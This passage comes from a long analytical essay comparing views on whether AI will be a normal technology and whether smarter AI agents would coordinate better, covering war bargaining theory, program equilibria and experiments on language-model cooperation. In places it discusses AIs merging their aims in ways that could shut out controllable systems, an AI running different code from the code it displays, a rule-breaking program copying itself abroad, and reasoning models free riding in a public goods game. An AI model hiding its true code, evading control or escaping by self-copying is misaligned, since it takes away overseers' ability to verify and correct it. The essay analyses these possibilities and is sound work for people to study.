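Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. A language model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters and secure browsers offer a better defence than restrictions on the model. The main alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think this would leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it wherever that model was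 used. Their preference for resilience closely follows Collingridge's advice.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disagreed with nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) dismisses the sepsis tool as a relic of the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy, install and learn each system. Now a doctor can type a question into ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% of doctors had used it in clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Millions of people kept using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, after an update led it to call itself "MechaHitler". In the group's scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are expert users,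 and few regulations slow them down.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors reported using AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The second-opinion figures are far below the 76%, presumably because the surveys asked about different things. They are also old for this field. A survey of doctors doesn't address the point about AI companies. If the main effect of AI is to speed up the research that produces better AI, it may not matter much how slowly hospitals adopt it.

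On speed limits, the AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took much longer because their software needed far more examples than a person does, and future systems may need fewer. They might also learn a great deal about society from the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT each day, without running any experiments. A reader who teaches motorcycling objected that learners may not be starting from scratch. To turn right, a rider has to point the handlebars slightly left, and beginners do this without instruction, perhaps because they are applying old reflexes to a new machine. If so, how quickly people learn to drive is weak evidence of how few examples a machine could manage with.

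However, many of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe lie outside the software. New drugs have to be tested on patients and new economic policies on countries, and societies are unlikely to let anyone run such experiments very quickly. An AI system that learned more from each trial would need fewer trials, but it would still need some. Neither side expects a sudden jump, though the AI Futures Project notes that continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

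The group accepts audits, monitoring and restricted access for systems about as capable as people, but doubts that they would work against anything much more capable. Email filters work because ordinary criminals won't spend a fortune to defeat them, and because the filters aren't secretly helping the criminals. An intelligence agency facing a hostile state can't assume either, so it also checks whether its own staff are spies. Alignment research is the equivalent check for AI systems. The analogy is persuasive if AI systems will far surpass people who have AI to help them, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The group's better objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the armed forces. Armed forces use models from the same companies as everyone else, so a government worried about military competition may refuse to restrain those companies at all.

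### Common ground, and what has changed since

In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is the joint statement that followed, published in the magazine Asterisk. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

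Bottlenecks are the reason for drawing the line there. When AI automates one part of a job, people move to the parts it can't yet do, and those parts then limit how fast the whole job goes. This stops working once AI can move to the new tasks as well as people can. The camps largely agree that the older theories depend on people being better than AI at moving to new tasks, but they disagree about when that will stop being true. Three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

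The agreement extended to policy. The joint statement calls alignment unsolved. It advises people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current ones from controlling critical systems. It asks governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. It also warns against reading too much into test scores, since AI might beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark the leading companies use at that time, and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029.

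In the statement, the two camps expected that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. That expectation already looks doubtful. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, but they accepted that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This evidence makes AI look less like a tool that works only while someone is using it, although it does not refute their main thesis, which is about what happens after a capability exists.

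In the same month, Kapoor and Narayanan had to explain how their theory applies to attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI's economic effects had so far been those of a normal technology, but argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI has dangers unknown even to its developers, and that these could justify extraordinary government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of adoption, so their case about misuse rests on whether defenders can keep up. For years, programs have been better than any person at finding software flaws. These programs were free for anyone to use, and defenders made them a core part of their work. The early internet was less secure, and for a time fifteen-year-olds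 could bring down major websites.

They also argued that restrictions would gain little time, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and rivals can match the leading models within months. Resilience would work better, but it requires legislators, government agencies, schools, hospitals and power companies to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government is bad at this because it has accumulated veto points and procedures over decades. This resembles Tainter's complaint about complexity, and it makes their theory less reassuring because the theory depends on institutions adapting.

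### Casper's nuclear analogy

Casper's pessimism begins with those institutions. In the post to which Habryka replied, Casper observed that engineers have virtually solved the problem of "nuclear alignment". Nuclear technology reliably makes electricity or destroys cities when its users want it to, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons.

He expects the same of AI. Alignment would be enough for safety only if the people in charge were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if interactions among many AI systems and institutions could not cause a catastrophe. He doubts both. Progress on alignment could increase the danger, since it makes AI more useful to people who would misuse it and brings more powerful systems sooner. He also thinks that presenting safety as a technical problem suits AI companies, because the solution then involves giving them trillions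 of dollars and a great deal of power.

A reader who works on technical alignment replied that both kinds of work are necessary. The reader argued that inventing the strictest form of containment for dangerous viruses was worthwhile, even though some laboratories study them without adequate precautions. On this view, one group should develop precautions and make them cheap, a second should persuade laboratories to use them, and a third should argue against the riskiest research. Casper agreed that such precautions are good to have, and said he was addressing companies that focus on alignment out of proportion to its usefulness. But he thought that alignment is more likely than not good enough already. The reader strongly disagreed, and expected that without better methods, more and more people would run profitable AI systems that were indifferent to whether humans lived.

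The nuclear analogy can't settle that disagreement, because it assumes the technical problem is solved and a bomb has no goals of its own. The joint statement is also evidence against Casper here, since even Narayanan and Kapoor signed the sentence describing alignment as unsolved. But his other claim still holds. Perfectly obedient AI systems would still leave rival governments as suspicious of one another as nuclear weapons did. His analogy also doesn't conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since they compare civilian AI to reactors and he is mainly thinking of bombs.

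### Markets as a superorganism

Things might go badly even without reckless leaders, according to Daniel Schmachtenberger and Nate Hagens (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a conversation of more than three hours on Hagens's podcast. Hagens describes the world economy as a superorganism. Families, companies and states organise themselves around profit, which requires energy, materials and technology. People have left it to markets to decide how much of these to use, and markets ignore the damage. Hagens adds that banks create money as loans but do not create the interest that borrowers owe on them, so the whole economy has to keep growing. (This step is doubtful, since banks spend much of the interest they receive and borrowers can earn it back.)

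AI would speed everything up. It makes work more efficient, but Hagens expects greater efficiency to increase total consumption. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Schmachtenberger uses a thought experiment to explain why nobody can easily opt out. A people who believe in the spirit of the buffalo refuse to castrate one and whip it to pull a plough. They grow less food than their neighbours, so their population stays smaller, they survive bad winters less well, and they lose when the two groups fight. Once a technology gives its users an advantage, everyone has to adopt it or something comparable. Alexander's fish farmers are in much the same position. This can happen even when the people involved are not selfish. An agency whose budget depends on how many hungry people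 it feeds may favour fertilisers and pesticides that ruin soil and kill pollinators, because officials who refused would be replaced by others who agreed.

This reverses Habryka's hope. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a more intelligent society with narrow goals will do more damage to whatever those goals leave out. Schmachtenberger and Hagens think such a society lacks wisdom, which would mean choosing goals that take account of everyone affected, including future generations. They fear that a society that chose such goals would lose to one that didn't.

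But refusing a technology doesn't always end in defeat. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many countries turned against nuclear power, and none suffered the fate of the buffalo people. Competition forces adoption only when the advantage is large and others can exploit it quickly. Schmachtenberger is impressed that a chatbot gained 100 million users in about six weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mostly count curious people, and note in their newsletter that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later.

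On other points they are closer to Hagens than the word "normal" suggests. They expect many of AI's worst effects to come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests. They describe their concern as "the current path of capitalism", but they don't expect it to threaten human survival.

Hagens differs more sharply from people who expect superintelligence. He says that human intelligence has always worked together with energy and materials, and that we are using up fossil fuels and minerals millions of times faster than they formed. He therefore fears that AI will bring physical limits closer by exhausting the resources the economy runs on. According to *AI 2027*, a superintelligence could push those limits far back, perhaps by surrounding the sun with solar collectors. The danger it describes is that AI will take control long before anything runs out.

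### If agents do most research and administration

All of these accounts assume that people still do most of the thinking and office work. That may change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also says that AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable but could come before most institutions are ready. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic sells the AI it is describing. But suppose that agents do come to carry out most research and administration.

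Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a footnote in their newsletter, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve this kind of self-improvement. They would have to concede more if agents also ran the offices, because part of their speed limit comes from the time that people and organisations take to learn new habits. Factory managers needed decades to learn how to use electricity, but every copy of an agent could receive a new procedure overnight. Clinical trials, construction and laws that require a human signature would still cause delays. Slow effects so far would offer little reassurance, since *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. AI systems would also take over much of the work of supervising other AI systems. People would then need to know whether they could trust the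 supervisors, and they could no longer treat alignment as a secondary defence.

Casper wants more government capacity, more openness about AI, and better preparation for disasters. If AI agents draft the regulations, read the audits and plan the emergency response, government institutions will work only as long as the agents do what officials intend. Nuclear weapons don't raise this problem because they play no part in their own regulation. Casper would then have to give up his sharp distinction between technical and institutional problems, though he could still argue that well-aligned agents would follow a reckless government's instructions as reliably as a decent one's.

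More of Schmachtenberger and Hagens's theory could still apply. Agents running rival companies would face the same pressure to adopt whatever worked, and they would need enormous amounts of electricity. But Hagens starts from the fact that humans are a social species who organise themselves around profit. If agents did the work and made the decisions, the economy might keep growing with few human workers or even customers, and human behaviour would be a poor guide to its direction. The agents might also agree to stop competing, which the buffalo people and their neighbours could not do.

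## Whether smarter agents should coordinate better in theory

AI agents could agree to stop competing only if they overcame the obstacles that stop people from doing so. Sometimes people don't know what others would settle for, or they quarrel over who gets the larger share. Sometimes they can't bind themselves to keep a promise, can't see whether others are keeping theirs, or want incompatible things. Habryka expects greater intelligence to ease most of these problems. Game theory offers a good way to check, because its standard models already assume players who never miscalculate. If coordination still fails in such a model, intelligence alone will not fix it.

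### War between states that make no mistakes

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states that understood the costs of war would ever fight one. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take the whole territory, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers peace if it gets more than 50, and B prefers peace if it gets more than 30, so both are better off with any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

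More generally, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, as shares of the prize, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the combined cost of the war, so some acceptable split exists whenever war costs anything. The result assumes that the states don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize, or use money to compensate for one they can't divide.

States may still fight because one of them has misjudged the odds. If A puts its chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 70%, A wants at least 50 and B at least 60, but they have only 100 to share. Two general staffs with the same facts could disagree like this because wars are complicated. Fearon classes such disagreements as bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to work things out. Habryka is right about this case, because two AI systems with the same facts and enough capacity should arrive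 at nearly the same odds, and there would again be splits that both sides could accept.

But the two sides usually have different information. Suppose A knows the odds of winning a war but not what the war would cost B. A thinks there is a 30% chance that the cost is 10, as before, and a 70% chance that it is 30, in which case B would let A take up to 90. If A demands 70, it is sure to get it. If A demands 90, it has a 70% chance of getting 90 and a 30% chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 78. A therefore does best to demand 90 and accept a 30% risk of a war that neither side wants.

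A could ask B how much a war would hurt it, but B would claim to be the tougher type whether or not it was, so A would learn nothing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was much better than the Russians supposed, but they could not prove it without revealing how they planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. Smarter leaders on both sides would not obviously have helped in either case, because they would still have needed a reason to believe the other side.

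### Promises that nobody can enforce

States that know everything about each other can still fail to make peace. One commenter on Wei Dai's post about AIs merging their goals suggested that wars happen only when the two sides disagree about who would win, so AIs would fight less if they were better at establishing the odds. Another commenter replied with an example in which both sides know that A would conquer B with 90% probability, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the faces. But if the tenth face comes up, A can attack anyway, and it would still win 90% of the time. The agreement therefore raises B's chance of being conquered to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B may well prefer to fight instead. B could also surrender in return for compensation, but A could seize the compensation once it was in charge.

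Fearon describes two common ways this commitment problem arises. One is an advantage to striking first. Suppose A would win the territory 75% of the time if it attacked first, but only 45% if B did. A now needs at least 65 to keep the peace and B needs at least 45, which together are more than the whole territory is worth. He doubts that the advantage has often been this large, even in 1914, but a smaller one still narrows the range of deals both sides would accept.

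The other is a shift in power. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and A's chance of winning a war rises from 20% now to 80% next year. If B attacks now, it expects 80% of 200, less the war's cost of 10, which is 150. If it waits, it gets at most 100 this year. Next year a war would be worth only 10 to B, so A would need to give it only slightly more than that, and B's total would be about 110. Compared with war now, both would gain if A handed over the whole 100 this year and promised B 60 of next year's. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep that promise next year, so B does better to attack now.

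Greater intelligence could make this worse, because a cleverer B would notice the coming shift sooner. Advanced AI might also make such shifts larger and faster if it produced something like the century of progress in a decade that Forethought describes, and one country achieved it first. Fearon mentions that the rising state could remedy the problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. With AI that might mean sharing chips, and somebody would again have to check that it had done so.

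### Programs that read each other's code

Apart from any difference in intelligence, software can show others its code, whereas people can't open their minds for inspection. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

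Suppose the two fishing villages from earlier let programs decide how they fish. Each submits a program that limits the catch if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise fishes freely. Two copies limit the catch, and each village earns 3. If either village submits anything else, the other's program fishes freely, and the village that switched earns at most 1. The villages cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once, with no court or fine. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot, since it cooperates only with its own clique, and acknowledge that other researchers had found it before Tennenholtz. The program is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect, even though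 the comment doesn't change how the program works.

Barasz and colleagues built programs that examine what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot if the system proves only true statements. But it is hard to guess what two FairBots will do, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem guarantees that it can also prove P. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.

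1. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each then cooperates, because that is how its code works, so P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the code, so the system can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem the system can prove P. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

A real program cannot search infinitely many proofs, but the result still holds for one that checks all proofs up to a large enough length. FairBot cooperates even with a program that would have cooperated regardless, which is a weakness for a player who cares only about its own payoff. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

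| | Meets an exact copy | Meets a reworded copy | Meets a program that always cooperates | Meets a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Takes advantage of it | Both defect |
| **FairBot** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| **PrudentBot** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Takes advantage of it | Both defect |

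These are real solutions to a problem that defeats perfectly rational players, but it isn't clear that they show smarter agents would coordinate better. CliqueBot only compares two pieces of text. It succeeds because each player has bound itself to a program and let the other read it, and a brilliant agent that nobody could read would not get the same benefit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extended the theory to programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation increased with transparency. They also note that the programs could be company bylaws or constitutions, so people already have a weak version of this device.

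*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot result a "proof of concept", which seems about right. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse than tournament programs, and nobody can yet prove much about what one will do. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so players who can read each other's code still have to settle on the better outcome.

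An AI may run different code from the code it shows to others. An AI that trusts whatever code it is shown is easy to cheat, and one that always reveals its true code may be easy to exploit in other ways. Greater intelligence does not solve this problem, because a proof about the displayed code does not establish that the machine is running it. Someone would have to inspect the machine, so coordination would still depend on a trustworthy inspector.

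### Merging aims

Bargaining and broken promises matter only because the parties want different things. Wei Dai's proposal would remove that difference by having two AIs each adopt the same compromise goals, in a way both could check, or together build a successor with those goals and hand it everything they control. If this worked, it would solve B's problem with the die, because no separate A would remain to go back on the deal.

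In the simplest version, each AI has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the successor maximises a weighted average of the two functions. Critics objected that an AI's aims may be spread through its neural network and tangled up with everything else it has learned, leaving no separate part to extract and average. Dai answered that AIs would only need a way to isolate the part of the network that encodes their aims, not a formula for them. If some designs made this impossible, he expected AIs with separable aims to outcompete them by merging and coordinating better. That assumes separable designs would be nearly as capable in other ways, and nobody knows whether they would be.

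Even if the two AIs' aims were separable, they would still have to agree on how much weight their successor should give each set. Utility has no natural unit, so "equal weights" has no obvious meaning when one AI's scale runs to ten and the other's to a million. If one set of aims is much easier to satisfy, the successor may neglect the other almost entirely. Differences in belief add a further complication. Andrew Critch, who works on the mathematics of AI cooperation, showed that an efficient merged agent would have to give more weight over time to whichever party had predicted events better. Each party might welcome this term beforehand, since each trusts its own predictions. But merging only moves the bargaining over shares to an earlier date.

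The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would be vastly better at coordination. He thinks even parties with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly, because many other things affect how well they work together. Two rescue teams that both want only to find a lost hiker may still search the same valley if their radios fail. Dai found this puzzling, since he thinks most coordination costs come from differences in values. He cites the shirking, infighting and red tape in large companies, which would largely disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. Both have a point, but a merged agent would presumably still have parts in different places with different information, so Hanson's other factors would not vanish.

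Dai also has a more general argument that does not depend on utility functions. Designers can explore far more kinds of minds than evolution has, some of those minds will coordinate much better than people do, and they will spread because coordination is such an advantage. But evolution has not filled the world with cooperators, because an animal that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing often does even better. Dai replies that he means cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, but the two villages had no such mechanism.

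If he is right, the ability to merge could conflict with human control. An AI that people can shut down or alter would be a poor partner for one that nobody can, so systems that developers kept controllable might be shut out of mergers and fall behind. Others expect coordination to improve gradually and unevenly. People would then notice power concentrating among AIs before it went too far, and AIs of unequal strength would still lose less by following laws than by fighting.

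### A limit on bargaining

Assume now that the parties can enforce any deal they like. They still have to agree on a price, and in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure makes this work perfectly. In their model, a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each privately knows what it is worth to them, the two values are independent, and the ranges in which they might lie overlap. The theorem rules out any procedure that meets all of these conditions:

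- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does
- both sides do best by acting on their true values
- neither expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider has to put in money.

Suppose, for example, that the object is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller. The buyer will be tempted to understate his value if that lowers the price. A procedure could remove that temptation by charging him the seller's 0.4, whatever value above that he reports. It could likewise pay the seller the buyer's 0.6, so that the seller gains nothing by overstating. Somebody else then has to supply the missing 0.2. Other procedures that complete every worthwhile trade need at least as large a subsidy on average, so without a subsidy some worthwhile trades have to fail.

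In the standard case, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best procedure, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple auction achieves this. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, over the values where trade is possible. In the example, the bid is about 0.48 and the ask about 0.52, so they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

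If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6. Under the best procedure it is 9/64, about 84% of that maximum. Seven out of sixteen worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

More computing power doesn't change these figures, because the buyer and seller in the theorem already calculate perfectly. The theorem also covers every procedure that relies on what the parties choose to report, including a trusted language model that hears two AI companies in private and the bargaining software that Krier imagines. In ordinary commerce, a loss of 16% is tolerable, and it shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market. The loss matters more when there are only two parties and failure to agree means war. Fearon cites the theorem as a reason to think that hidden information causes the most trouble when the range of acceptable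 deals is narrow.

AI could get round the theorem by making private values checkable. A seller with an unusually high value would want to prove it. Buyers would then assume that any seller who refused to prove their value had a lower one, so the seller with the next highest value would want to prove it too, and so on down. This works for prices but less well for military secrets, as Japan's leaders found, because an enemy can use what it learns.

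### When both sides get smarter

Martín Soto, a researcher who studies conflict between AIs, has questioned the presumption that a superintelligence could coordinate because it could do almost anything else. As a machine gets better at Go, it finds it easier to beat a given human but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves equally. Soto thinks that reaching an agreement that wastes nothing is more like playing the copy. Smarter parties can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but they can also find cleverer ways to get a bit more for themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an easy peace among superintelligences, which requires assuming that their skill at cooperating grows faster than their skill at gaining an advantage.

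Soto's argument shows that intelligence does not guarantee that superintelligences would coordinate successfully, not that they would fail. For example, an AI that is superhuman at catching cheats may have to monitor others that are superhuman at cheating, and which of them wins depends on the details. The inspector has an advantage where it can rely on mathematical proofs, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a valid proof stays valid however cunning its author is. But a program that breaks an agreement may be harder to catch than a person, because it has no body to hide and might copy itself to another country and carry on under a new name.

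Intelligence may even be a handicap when a party can gain by committing itself first. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 as a commitment race. In the dispute over the territory, suppose A irrevocably binds itself to fight unless it gets 68. B gives in, because it would get 32 by doing so and only 30 by fighting. B could have done the same to A by binding itself to fight unless it got 48, which would have left A with 52. Each therefore wants to commit first, and thinking delays it. If both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 116 and they go to war.

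Here the party that foresees the other's commitment backs down, so better forecasting, normally an advantage, can be a disadvantage. B might respond by committing never to give in to such threats, but A might foresee that too, or commit before thinking about it. AI systems that could bind themselves, as FairBot does, would escape some of the problems Fearon describes but be more exposed to this one. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the parties being able to make commitments that others can see and believe. If they can, they might also agree early on to a fair procedure for dividing things, though they would have to agree on what is fair before one of them committed to its own terms.

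### Planning an economy full of planners

A central planner would avoid bargaining. The classic objection to central planning is Hayek's knowledge problem, which is also Krier's starting point. In Hayek's 1945 example, a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why. A planner would have to collect what each manufacturer knows about substitutes, stocks and customers, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived.

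Advanced AI could collect and process more of this knowledge. A planner with enough sensors and computers might manage the economy of 1945 rather well, but it would face a different economy, because manufacturers would have AI too. They would design more products, revise their plans by the minute, and try to profit by predicting the planner's decisions. To foresee what a million agents would do, if each reasoned about as well as the planner, the planner might need roughly a million times the computing power of one agent. Making everybody's computers ten times faster would not change that ratio.

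This argument depends on how much computing power the planner has relative to everyone else, so it doesn't prove that planning must fail. Planners may not need to predict every agent, just as an electricity company can forecast demand without knowing who will boil a kettle. A government could also improve the ratio by keeping most of the computing power for itself, and a singleton that ran all the agents would not have to guess their plans. Hayek's problem would then be less severe because the planner would have fewer independent minds to deal with. This change would come from how power was distributed and would not require an especially clever planner.

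### The costs that AI agents cut and create

Plenty of everyday coordination fails because arranging it is too much trouble, and this is where the case that AI could help is strongest. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists examine what happens when AI agents shop, negotiate and apply for jobs on people's behalf. They expect the savings to come from agents that are cheap, tireless and reasonably competent, and do not consider superintelligence. Transaction costs are mostly human labour, and agents could eventually do all of it for very little money.

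Cheap agents would also make some better procedures practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley found a way of matching two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Few markets use it, because everyone would have to rank a very long list of options. An agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph about what its owner wants. Agents can also help people get information without revealing their own. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question itself reveals something about the applicant. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every question the law allows, the employer can't infer anything from the question.

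The new costs, such as the flood of job applications that one of Krier's readers described, arise mostly because everyone has an agent. Firms also make their prices harder to compare, or design their pages to influence agents instead of people. One person can pose as thousands, so markets need ways to check who is real. Some remedies deliberately bring friction back. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social networks might charge for each post, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge agents that read their pages.

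Easier searching and bargaining may not produce the expected results either. Many economists predicted that the internet would make sellers of the same product charge the same price, but this largely didn't happen. When products differ, easier searching can raise prices, because buyers find what suits them best and become less willing to switch. Agents can also haggle for much longer, for example by starting in January 2026 to negotiate a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. In the usual models, people settle quickly because they lose out by waiting, so agents that lose little by waiting have less reason to compromise.

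Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question, but their list suggests where to look for evidence. An agent lets its owner make each bargain with less effort, while everyone else has to deal with the congestion and fake identities. Each owner therefore has a reason to send out more applications, offers and posts than is good for the group, just as the fish farmers had a reason to release too much waste. A platform can charge for the nuisance, but only on its own site and only if it can tell who caused it.

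## What experiments and incidents show about capability and cooperation

In experiments, more able people cooperate more under certain conditions. Experimenters can test for this because real players differ in ability, unlike the players in game theory's standard models.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students a standard abstract reasoning test that involved completing visual patterns. They put the higher scorers in one group and the lower scorers in another, without telling the students how they had chosen the groups. On a later day, pairs within each group played a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round a pair had a 75% chance of playing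 again, and when their match ended they got new partners from the same group.

The higher and lower scorers began by cooperating about equally often. Cooperation then rose to almost complete among the higher scorers and fell among the lower scorers. The gap came from small differences that added up, mainly in how reliably players returned a partner's cooperation. The gap disappeared when the experimenters made further rounds less likely.

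The two villages on the lake show why repetition matters. Suppose that after every season there is a 75% chance of another, and that each village limits its catch until the other cheats, then fishes freely for good. A village that always limits its catch can expect a total of 3 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.75² × 3 and so on, or 12. A village that cheats at once gets 5 and then 1 a season, for an expected total of 8. If the chance of another season is only 25%, the totals are 4 and about 5.3, so cheating yields more. A clever village therefore does better by considering later seasons when the chance of another is 75%, but thinking ahead gives it no reason to limit its catch when the chance is 25% or the villages face the dilemma only once.

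This does support Habryka, since intelligence led to cooperation without a court or fines to enforce it. But the rules of the experiment already made cooperation worthwhile, because each player saw exactly what the other had done and would probably meet them again. Rival states often can't see what the other side is doing, and after a war they may never deal with each other again.

### Free riding without a stated goal

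Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested language models in a public goods game, which works like Olson's flood wall. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so in a group of seven an agent got back only 0.23 of each token it contributed. Each round, agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, each member received another 20 tokens and could spend each one to give another member a token or take three away. An agent ended the round with 52 tokens if everybody contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

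Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the earlier experiment on which the game was based. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed 5.4. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less, which the researchers counted as free riding. The four ordinary models they tested never free rode.

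The study's title is too sweeping, though, because the reasoning models differed widely. OpenAI's o3-mini free rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at the medium one, and 30% of the time at the high one. The 30% figure and the 51% for o1-preview each come from a single run, because the runs were expensive. High contributions also didn't guarantee high earnings. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned less, presumably because its agents spent more on punishing one another. At the high setting, o3-mini's agents ended an average round with 37 tokens, so they would have done better by contributing nothing and not punishing one another.

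Two features of the game limit the comparison with people in repeated dilemmas. The experimenters gave the agents new identities in every round, so an agent could not identify a partner that had treated it well before. They also gave the models no goal. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is the textbook economic answer for this kind of game. A model that has learned a lot of economics may recognise the game and repeat that answer. If so, the experiment shows which goal a model assumes when given none, and is weaker evidence of how well it cooperates when asked to.

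### Unwilling or incompetent?

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, dealt with that problem by giving the agents a shared goal and letting them help each other without losing anything. Ten copies of one model played employees of a company. Each always had two tasks to do, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who held each piece. Agents could request pieces, send copies of their own and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. The obvious best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, answer every request and submit each task as soon as possible. A simple program that followed this policy completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

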